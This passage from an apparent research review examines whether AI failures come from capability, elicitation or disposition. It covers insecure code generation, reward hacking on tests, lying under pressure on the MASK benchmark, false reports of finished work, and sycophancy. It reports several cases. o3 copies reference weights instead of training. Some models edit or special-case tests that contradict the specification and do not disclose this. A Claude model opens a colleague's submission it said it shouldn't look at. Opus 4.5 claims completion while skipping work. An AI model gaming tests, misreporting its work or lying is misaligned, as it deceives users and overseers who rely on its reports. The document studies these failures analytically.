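The four main models scored between 88.9 and 92.3 per cent on the questions. Patir and colleagues subtract from this score the share of programs that both work and resist attack, and report a gap of 47.9 percentage points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. (The differences in their published tables average about 39 and 72 points, so the CWEval figure must come from some other way of averaging.)

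Subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't measure the gap cleanly, because the two have different chance levels and the tasks differ in difficulty. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a working web application. Each question also tests only one rule, while each attack involves three relevant rules on average and the program has to work as well.

Models with similar quiz scores can differ greatly in programming ability. Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.2 per cent on the quiz and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1, but Llama produced secure, working applications in 0.5 per cent of BaxBench tasks and Claude in 28.1 per cent. The gap between a model's quiz and BaxBench scores therefore depends mostly on how well it builds software. The quiz also did not show models their own programs, so a high score shows that a model knows the rules, but not that it would recognize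 a breach of them in its own code.

The results are more informative when split by outcome. "With tools" means the model could use files and a command line through OpenAI's Codex software.

| Benchmark and model | Doesn't work | Works but open to attack | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Qwen2.5-14B | 31.1% | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 60.5% |
| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with tools | 3.4% | 5.0% | 91.6% |
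| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-14B | 87.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 47.4% | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with tools | 41.8% | 16.4% | 41.8% |

On BaxBench, most of Qwen's applications did not work, even apart from security, and none of the systems in the main comparison built a working application in Rust. Much of the 72.9-point gap therefore comes from an inability to build a working program, at least in one attempt. But on CWEval, tools almost closed the gap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini without changing its weights or teaching it anything about security, so most of its failures on short tasks were elicitation failures.

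A security reminder also helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini more than Blain and Noiseux's instruction helped their models. On CWEval, the share of its programs that were both secure and working rose from 60.5 to 72.3 per cent, although Qwen's rose only from 41.2 to 42.9. Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its own code was less successful. The share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs that were secure rose from 71.3 to 95.8 per cent, but the share of all its programs that worked fell from 84.9 to 59.7. In one case, it switched to a better encryption method, but the rest of the task couldn't decrypt the output.

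The third layer sorts working programs into four outcomes. A "principled success" blocks the attack with the expected defence. A program that is "secure by other means" blocks it with a defence the judges weren't looking for, such as checking that a file path stays inside the permitted folder instead of comparing it with a list of allowed paths. A "compliant but vulnerable" program contains a recognizable defence that doesn't work. An "actuation failure" lacks the expected defence and is open to attack.

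SafeCoder, a version of Qwen with extra security training, supplied examples of the last two. In one task, an attacker could insert line breaks into a web server's reply. SafeCoder's code checked only that the attacker's text was valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, which allows line breaks. This looks like a capability failure, because the model included a defence but aimed it at the wrong danger. In another task, its code placed a user's text directly into a web page without first making it harmless. Patir and colleagues attribute this to a failure to recognize that the rule applied, but a habit of leaving out the defence would produce the same program.

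Across all working programs, 1,100 cases were secure without the expected defence, and 287 had the defence but remained open to attack. A scanner that looks for particular defences can therefore flag secure programs and pass vulnerable ones. In Blain and Noiseux's result, too, a model that responded to their instruction by limiting n in some unexpected way might still have counted as vulnerable. Patir's judges also make mistakes; their overall verdicts agreed with a human's about 82 per cent of the time.

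### Reasoning that mentions the danger

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, we can see whether it noticed a flaw. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six recent open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 173 programming tasks. Depending on the model, 13.2 to 35.6 per cent of working programs failed security tests on the CWEval benchmark, and 42.6 to 61.3 per cent failed on SecCodeBench. When the reasoning contained a word such as "secure" or "vulnerability", 5.4 to 61.1 per cent of the programs were still insecure.

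A keyword is weak evidence of recognition, since a model can write "security" without having found a flaw. One example is more convincing. Qwen3.6 had to build a web address by putting a user's text in front of a trusted domain name. The character "#" ends the part of an address that names the site, so a user who enters `evil.com#` can send the request to evil.com. Early in its reasoning, the model noted that "#" and "?" would make the text invalid. It then wrote a check that rejected only slashes and empty text, reread the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it.

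Han and colleagues then tried to prevent such failures in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, using tasks on which the model had written at least one insecure program in five attempts. Their system, SecReason, scans each statement as the model drafts it. When a rule detects a flaw, the system pauses the model and inserts a warning into its reasoning. The warning quotes the line, gives the type of flaw and suggests a fix. The model then continues. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced a secure, working program.

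| Help given | Qwen, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, CWEval | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Prompt to meet strict security needs and reread the draft | 66.2 | 57.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 |
| Same prompt, plus notes on the relevant type of flaw | 87.7 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| Warning after the program was finished | 84.6 | 67.2 | 96.1 | 77.3 |
| Warning during writing | 88.2 | 72.8 | 98.1 | 81.4 |

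The prompt alone removed more than half of the failures, which is strong evidence of elicitation failure in these models. This result conflicts with Blain and Noiseux's. The difference may come from the models' ability to reason before answering, the instruction to reread the draft, the choice of tasks or how each study detected flaws.

Notes about the relevant type of flaw helped further, most clearly on CWEval. This is consistent with the model failing to notice which rule applies, although the notes also contained examples of secure code that it could copy. Warnings given after the program was finished worked almost as well as warnings given during writing, so most of the benefit seems to come from pointing out the flaw rather than from catching it before the model writes the rest of the program.

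The warnings were unrealistically good because an AI agent had written the detection rules by studying these two models' own programs for the same tasks. When Han and colleagues built rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97.0 per cent of flaws in that half but only 7.0 per cent in the other. With a standard public set of rules, the share of secure, working programs across both benchmarks reached 27.7 per cent for Qwen and 23.2 per cent for Gemma. The high figures show what the models can do when warnings reliably identify their mistakes, but they don't measure how well a scanner would protect a new project.

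They do show that the models could make most of the repairs. Even when Han and colleagues removed the suggested fix from the warning, about 60 per cent of attempts still produced a secure, working program. The models also fixed some of their own mistakes without help. In programs that turned out secure, the scanner raised 70 alarms during the reasoning, and 45 of them concerned real flaws in a draft that the model later corrected.

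Han and colleagues read the model's reasoning for all 187 failures that remained under the security prompt and found that it had identified the vulnerability in 72 per cent of them. In some of these, it declined to fix the flaw because the user hadn't asked for a fix or because another part of the system should deal with it. Those look like disposition failures, since the prompt had already set strict security requirements. In others, it attempted a fix that was incomplete, which points to capability. Han and colleagues don't report how many cases belong to each group. In the remaining 28 per cent, the model checked for unrelated risks and missed the vulnerability. These findings rely on the model's written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to what determined its answer.

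### Cheating on the tests

When an automatic test scores a program, a model can sometimes score well without doing the work, by taking a shortcut the user would not accept. This is called reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often did this on its research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the most affected task, in which a model must speed up a training script while leaving the trained weights almost unchanged. The shortcut is to skip the training and copy the reference weights. METR found that o3 cheated on this task in almost every run, and that several changes to the prompt made little difference.

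The replication ran the task ten times with o3, and a language-model judge classified all ten runs as cheating. In the visible fragments of its reasoning, o3 wrote "There's a hack" and "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". Telling o3 that it had to train its own model and couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three runs in ten.

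This is more direct evidence of a disposition failure than the `malloc` experiment. The seven honest runs show that o3 could make a real attempt, and the explicit ban on copying made clear what the user wanted. The threat of disqualification added no information about the task. However, the replication covers only one task, one older model and ten runs per prompt.

An agent can notice a shortcut without recognizing it as a fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they took one. In 404 of those runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method. It presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 291 of the 404 and openly doubted the method in the other 113, about 17 per cent of all 681 runs.

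Recognition was much clearer in an experiment with newer models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. One specification asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation and capitalization, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The prompt told models to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and added that code had to pass every test to be accepted. They counted an attempt as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test.

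Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. These three models recognized the conflict between the specification and the tests in their reasoning in 95 per cent of cases, but clearly disclosed it in only 27 per cent. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts, which included two more models.

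That sentence settled a conflict in the instructions, so the models' choice to satisfy the test looks like an elicitation failure. A human programmer might also have special-cased the odd test to get the work accepted. The models' failure to report that the test contradicted the specification is harder to excuse, because they could have reported it in one sentence and still passed.

For this reason, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids contradictory tests and makes honest success look possible. In its software category, an agent has to fix a problem in a project whose stored history contains the real fix, and looking for that fix counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for it, while Muse Spark 1.3 did on 50 per cent of tasks and Kimi K3 on 53 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's good result on code didn't carry over to other work. It cheated in every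 attempt in four of the other categories, including one where agents wrote a story for an interviewer. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

In a single CheatBench run on a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's submission, but opened the submission in its next command.

Training can lead models to produce flaws they recognize. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reward hacking increased in all four models trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Prohibiting the exploits in the training prompts delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. One model correctly identified the exploits as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

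## Evidence from honesty about knowledge and finished work

The coding models that passed a contradictory test without mentioning the contradiction misled their users about the finished work. A model can also mislead people about the world by stating something it has reason to doubt. In both cases a truthful reply would have taken one more sentence, so inability is a less obvious explanation than for a web application that doesn't run. But it is hard to show that the model had the truth available when it wrote the falsehood.

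### Beliefs and statements under pressure

A false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake, and most tests of truthfulness count both as wrong answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates them by comparing what a model states under pressure with how it answers neutral questions. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known value, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4 per cent. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about the fact three times and, if the question has a yes-or-no answer, two more questions about related details. If the model's answers are consistent, they call them its belief. A second language model converts the belief and the pressured statement into values, and a program checks whether they match.

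A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answer to neutral questions, even if the statement is true. Suppose the poverty rate is 11.4 per cent, but a model consistently puts it at 15 per cent. If the model writes 11.4 per cent under pressure, that counts as a lie, whereas 15 per cent would be an honest mistake. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither does any reply from a model whose neutral answers disagree with each other.

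Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten leading models of early 2025, ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. These figures are approximate, since the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). If the models had lied because they couldn't produce the true answer, those trained with more computation should have been more honest.

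The neutral answers nearly rule out a capability failure, because the model gives the answer it believes when someone simply asks. It is less clear that the lies are disposition failures. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the kinds of pressure applied, including requests for disinformation, half-written drafts that already contain falsehoods, and system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that encourage a false story. In many of these cases, the person giving the instructions wants the falsehood, so a model that supplies it would pass the Codex test, although readers of the press statement might object. When Ren and colleagues put an instruction to be honest before each prompt, honesty rose by 12.2 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 8.8 in Llama-2-13B, both old models, but many lies remained.

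Many newer models lie much less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published results, gives honesty rates of 89.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4 for Claude Mythos Preview. But later models haven't always improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows a system prompt telling it to assert something it knows to be false. Other developers' models vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts Meta's Code World Model at around 45 per cent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 88.3.

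A model can score higher on MASK without telling the truth more often. The usual score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasion raises it. Suppose a model tells the truth in 40 of 100 examples, lies in 40 and evades in 20, for a score of 60. If further training turns 30 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 90, although the model still tells the truth in only 40 examples. *Smarter models lie less*, which argues that MASK is close to its ceiling, objects to the score for this reason. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators replied that a model that always evades tells no lies, which is a fair defence of the score as a measure of lying. But a model that evades hasn't flagged anything, so the score is weak evidence of whether models volunteer what they know.

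Broken output can also lower the lie rate. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports training that halved the lie rates of two reasoning models on 300 MASK examples with questions not seen in training. Another version of the training gave one of the models, QwQ, a low lie rate too. But its reasoning under pressure never finished in 32 per cent of cases, and about 10 per cent of its replies answered a question the model had invented.

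### Whether a model knows that it doesn't know

MASK excludes examples on which a model has no consistent belief, but those are where it has most reason to express doubt. In an early study of model uncertainty, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate how likely their own answers were to be true and whether they would know the answer to a question.

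Current models still differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance. On AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions, researchers take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly, rather than partly wrongly or not at all. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports shares of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences may come mostly from how readily each model guesses, a behaviour that training rewards. They don't show whether GPT-5.5 could have recognized which of its answers to withhold.

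*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests this with a game that doesn't rely on what models report about themselves. Researchers first gave each of 11 models a full set of questions to see which it got right. Each model then played in a team, where it could answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. The team aimed to get as many right answers as possible, so a model that could tell what it didn't know would pass on those questions and answer the rest.

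Eight of the 11 models beat their own earlier accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on factual questions with short written answers. Much of the difference came from the format. When the researchers turned the factual questions into multiple choice, several models that had failed succeeded. This would make sense if seeing the right answer helps a model judge whether it knows it.

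Accuracy in the game also depends on how cautious a model is. GPT-4.1 answered too often, and Grok-3 passed on too many questions. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right the first time. Most models did better than chance on every kind of question, but the highest correlation was only 0.32. A model would get that score if it answered 33 of 50 questions it knew and 17 of 50 it didn't. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.8, roughly that of Yona and colleagues' simulated model, which had to withhold half of its right answers to avoid most of its errors. Some of the score may come from surface cues, such as question length.

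The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and more recent ones generally did better, so current models may do better still. For the models in the game, the result supports a mixed diagnosis. They had a signal of their own ignorance that they could act on, so they could have avoided some confident wrong answers. But the signal was weak, and on many questions they couldn't have flagged doubt reliably under any grading scheme.

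The newest evidence on this point is indirect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 therefore seems more willing to answer, but about as good as Mythos 5 at telling good answers from bad.

### Reports of work that isn't finished

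A model reporting on its own work doesn't have to recall an obscure fact, because the record of what it did is usually in its context. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described how often such reports are wrong in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The account draws mainly on experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

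On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of the work and said it had finished. It tended to skip difficult parts that a program couldn't easily check. When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically answered immediately that it had not. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the model reported only that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when trying to use the machines. When asked about it, the model could say that the script had failed.

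In another case, models built a dataset of multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts. For example, to name the capital of the country where Chopin was born, you first have to know that the country is Poland. Each question in the dataset already contained an intermediate answer like this, which defeated the dataset's purpose. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model displayed a neatly formatted sample without comment. It named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

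This is one expert's experience, on tasks chosen for other reasons and without a count of successes and failures. Greenblatt often works on problems near the limit of what the models can do, in long runs without supervision, and expects these faults to be rarer in ordinary programming. Greenblatt is also unsure how far each kind of failure reflects misalignment and how far it reflects a lack of ability:

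| What the model did | Greenblatt's reading |
|---|---|
| Left parts of a task undone and reported success | Probably a habit from reinforcement learning, but unclear whether the model had the omission clearly in view |
| Showed a flawed dataset without comment | Unclear whether this is misalignment or purely a limit on capability |
| Failed to mention its own cheating | More clearly misalignment |
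| Quietly relaxed the constraints of a hard problem | A mix: it misunderstands, and it doesn't check whether the change is reasonable |
| Avoided testing a program from end to end | Probably an effect of low rewards for failed tests, plus poor engineering judgment |

Readers who disagreed with the account mostly accepted the observations but disputed their significance. One, who works at an AI company, replied that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure about the covering up. Another reader thought that the problems lie on the border between alignment and capability, and that sorting them into one or the other may not help much. A third objected to Greenblatt's remark that a colleague who behaved like this would seem pathologically dishonest. This reader argued that a manager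 who saw a hundred new employees make the same first mistake wouldn't call them all dishonest.

The comparison with new employees is reasonable when the subject is character, since a model normally starts each conversation without memory of the last. It is weaker when the subject is causes, because employees have different histories, while the same weights produce all of the model's reports. An error that recurs in the same direction is therefore good evidence of a default.

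Greenblatt instructed Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and not to stop early, but the model often ignored the instructions. It helped to add a checklist, a separate reviewer, a rule that blocked the model from exiting until it confirmed completion, and a second agent that assigned any missing work. Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to particular problems resolved one aspect by about 80 per cent and another by about 50 per cent. Part of the failure was therefore due to poor elicitation, but correcting it took much more than a clearer request and slowed the work.

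### What the 2026 measurements add

Anthropic has since used a classifier to search several models' reinforcement-learning episodes for a blatant form of misreporting, in which the final report contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that all the models shared, it flagged 0.59 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also states in the system card that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

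These rates are far lower than Greenblatt's description of Opus 4.6 would suggest, but they are consistent with it. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and a report that leaves out a flaw may not contradict anything. The results also depend heavily on the test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of an earlier Anthropic system card, cites a test of summaries of coding work in which 65.2 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, about 140 times the classifier's rate for the same model. Fable 5's rate was 4.6 per cent. Opus 4.6's score of 90.3 per cent on MASK is also poor evidence about its reports on its own work, because resisting a request to lie is different from volunteering bad news.

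Progress also varies between developers. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still includes advice for when the model's turn ends before the work is done.

Models that can tell when they are being tested raise a further doubt. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to one of the model's choices, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. If models are more candid when they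 detect a test, some of the improvement in honesty scores won't carry over to ordinary work.

### From "it admitted this" to "it knew"

Greenblatt concludes from an immediate admission only that the model "might know at some level" that it hadn't finished, not that it knew about the fault all along. Even this weaker conclusion needs support, because two other processes could produce the same admission. The question could prompt the model to inspect its transcript for the first time, or the model could take the question as a hint that something is wrong and agree.

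Greenblatt reports that asking a model to look for issues sometimes leads it to assume that there is one. In one case, the model kept asking where the issue was when there was none. In a reply to Greenblatt, someone who runs a software security company said that when a model asked to scan code finds nothing wrong, it tends to report trivial non-problems. The obvious control is to ask the same question about work that is complete and count how often the model wrongly admits to a flaw, but Greenblatt doesn't report such a count.

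Ren and colleagues come closer to this control. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, they asked it whether its reply had been truthful, in a follow-up designed to remove the pressure. Its answers matched their verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases in which it had clearly lied or clearly told the truth. If GPT-4o made mistakes at the same rate for lies and truths, its d' would be about 2, well above chance. GPT-4o could therefore recognize many of its lies afterwards, though Ren and colleagues don't report separate rates of missed lies and false confessions.

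Even when the question contains no hint, a model that admits a fault may have found it only by rereading the transcript when asked. One test would be to give the transcript to a different model and ask the same question. If that model finds the fault just as easily, the admission is no evidence of earlier knowledge, because anyone reading the text could have made it. A fresh copy of the same model would be a poor control, since the same weights reading the same text would reproduce the original's internal activations. Greenblatt makes a related point about Opus 4.5's explanations of its behaviour. When asked about a time limit it had invented, Opus 4.5 replied that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this explanation little more weight than another model's reading of the transcript, because Opus 4.5 probably has too little access to its own internal processes.

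A second game in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* gives that caution some support. Researchers told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked them to choose a different one. To succeed, a model would have to work out what it had said before. Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the earlier response was lost, but the researchers suspect that nearly all the models used a strategy other than working out their earlier answer. If models are bad at reconstructing even a multiple-choice answer, their accounts of what they had in mind during a long task deserve little trust.

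Better evidence comes from what a model wrote before anyone questioned it. Ozer and Nti's cheating models nearly always noted the contradictory test in their reasoning, though they seldom disclosed it. Later questions can't have prompted those notes. Some of Greenblatt's cases have weaker evidence of this kind. In one, Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, and in its report it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The model had evidently registered that the old functions remained, although it may not have registered that this defeated the purpose. In the failed-script case, the errors were in the model's context before it reported success. In the flawed-dataset case, the model showed recognition only after it was questioned, so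 it could just as easily have found the flaws then by inspecting the data afresh.

Models also don't always admit a fault when asked. Opus 4.5 had to state that it had completed everything before it could exit Greenblatt's checklist, and it sometimes did so when this was false. It also gave AI reviewers excuses for unfinished work, yet responded readily to the slightest hint from a human user. If it had only needed a prompt to check its work, the checklist and the reviewers should have worked about as well as the human. But when a physicist who used Claude to help write a paper asked it to double-check, Claude reported no further mistakes, although it had altered a plot to make it look smoother. An admission is therefore useful evidence of a fault, but the lack of one doesn't show that the work is sound.

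Training models to confess may have the same limit, which could be why the confession training that Yona and colleagues cite didn't carry over to hallucinations. A model can report a violation that is clear from its own transcript, but the transcript may contain no sign that a date is invented.

Classifying the failure doesn't always require knowing what the model knew. A human contractor would learn nothing new about the work from being asked "Did you complete the full instructions?", and a report of success has already answered that question. By Barnes's rule, a model that corrects its report when asked this has a bad default, whether it concealed the omission or claimed success without checking. Asking whether a dataset has any issues is a real hint that would make many people look harder, so a model's failure to mention the issues before being asked could equally be an elicitation failure.

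## Evidence from sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of what the model would otherwise say. It tests the three explanations more cleanly than an insecure program or an unfinished task does, because avoiding it takes no extra skill. If a model would answer "helium" when the user expresses no opinion, but answers "hydrogen" to agree with a user, it only has to give the answer it already has to avoid sycophancy. Researchers can check beforehand that the model has this answer by asking the question neutrally and keeping only the questions it gets right.

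### Screening out ignorance

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used an unusually strict version of this check in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. The lead author is not the Chen of the Codex paper. They started with 2,476 four-option questions from subjects such as astronomy and virology, and put each through four screens. Suppose the right answer is helium, option D, and hydrogen is option B.

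1. With no opinion in the prompt, the model has to prefer D.
2. The researchers swap the two labels but leave the text in place, so helium is still last in the list but now has the letter B. The model has to follow helium to B, and to do the same when they swap labels with each of the other wrong options.
3. They swap the text instead, so helium moves up to second place, next to the letter B. The model again has to follow it in all three swaps.
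4. The user states a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". A question passes if at least one of the three wrong opinions makes the model prefer that option to the right one.

The first three screens establish that the model knows the answer. A model that merely favours the letter D, or has memorized that letter from a published answer key, could pass the first screen but would fail the swaps. The sycophancy rate is the share of these known questions that also pass the fourth screen.

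For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of three wrong opinions changed 32.8 per cent of the answers, so a wrong opinion picked at random would change between about 11 and 33 per cent. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the rate was 38.6 per cent for Llama, 10.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and 0.8 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

This design nearly rules out ignorance, but the model may still have been unable to resist a wrong opinion without reasoning first. It had to complete a reply that already began "I believe the answer is (", so it couldn't reason before answering or say that it disagreed.

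### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the resulting numbers are called activations. Chen and colleagues ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it, one part of the model at a time. If copying a part's activations restored the right answer, that part had carried the opinion's influence.

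Around layer 12 in Llama, the opinion began to affect the position where the answer would appear, but the model didn't retrieve an answer there until after layer 16. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and replacing the output of four of them cut sycophancy on the selected questions from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Mostly the same heads carried it when the question had no lettered options, when the opinion came after the model had already answered correctly, and when the user described hydrogen without naming it.

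The stated opinion comes before the answer and biases the model's search for it, which doesn't fit a model that first settles on helium and then overrides it. Asking "Are you sure?" seems to work differently. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same in both cases, and several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. So "it knew and held back" may describe a model giving in to doubt better than one adopting a stated opinion.

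Chen and colleagues also examined the version of Llama that had only been pre-trained. Seven of its ten strongest opinion heads were also in the finished model's top ten. The finished model's ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had after pre-training alone, while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. This is good evidence for a disposition failure, at least in this model. Pre-training supplied the tendency, and later training, which often rewards replies that people rate highly, strengthened it without damaging the ability to answer.

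### One habit or several

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy is a single habit, in which case evidence about one form of it would apply to the others. They used simple sums and factual questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations of replies without it from the average of replies with it to get a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, called steering, should make the behaviour more common.

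In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical), but by layer 25 the two directions were nearly unrelated (0.07). Praise stayed separate from both throughout. Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and shifted the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. Steering praise changed praise by 9.3 points and agreement by about 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern less cleanly, with a 38.8-point change in praise and a side effect of 7.9 points.

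Agreement and praise can therefore change independently. But the questions were so easy that the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim, so these experiments mostly created sycophancy rather than removing it. On harder questions, where Qwen had accepted the user's misinformation 49.8 per cent of the time, steering false agreement still had 4.5 times as much effect on that behaviour as on the others. The difference between true and false agreement may also partly reflect whether the answer is true, rather than why the model agreed.

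Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement further into factual and opinion cases. In factual cases, the model stops correcting a false claim when the user pushes back. In opinion cases, it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view. They trained probes (simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations) on one kind and tested them on the other. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases ranked a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one 98 per cent of the time on factual cases and 91 per cent on opinion cases. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 91 and 61 per cent, where chance is 50. The two kinds seem to share a representation in Gemma but not in Llama. Steering Llama along two separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with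 14 per cent for one combined direction.

A third study, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), looked for different reasons why models agree. It put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations with social pressure and used system prompts to make it warm, flattering or afraid of conflict. A language model that read only the replies identified which of five conditions produced them 57.8 per cent of the time. Probes on the activations separated the three modes and the neutral condition perfectly, but activations reflect the system prompt, which differed between conditions. Without the personas, probes still reached 96.7 per cent, but the situations used to induce each mode also differed. The three modes shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads, and removing the directions specific to each mode hardly changed the output.

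These studies all find that a single sycophancy score can hide different behaviours, but their results differ on how separate those behaviours are. The best-supported distinction is between sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement. Different kinds of agreement share a mechanism in some models but not in others, and Jain and colleagues' three modes look more like variations on one mechanism than separate mechanisms. A diagnosis for one form of sycophancy in one model may therefore not hold for other forms or other models.

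### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied when a model that reasons in writing commits itself to the user's answer, which the evidence above doesn't show. The study used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user mentions a personal stake or uncertainty, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. For every sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko sampled 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. A sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor" if including it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points.

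One user, whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami, asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and wrote that it was leaning towards the user's answer. The log-odds of the right answer fell from +5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour to 11 to 1 against.

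Duszenko also tested whether a probe could detect the tendency earlier. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, its accuracy was 55 to 68 per cent depending on the model; chance would be 50 per cent. By the end of the anchor sentence, its accuracy was 73 to 78 per cent.

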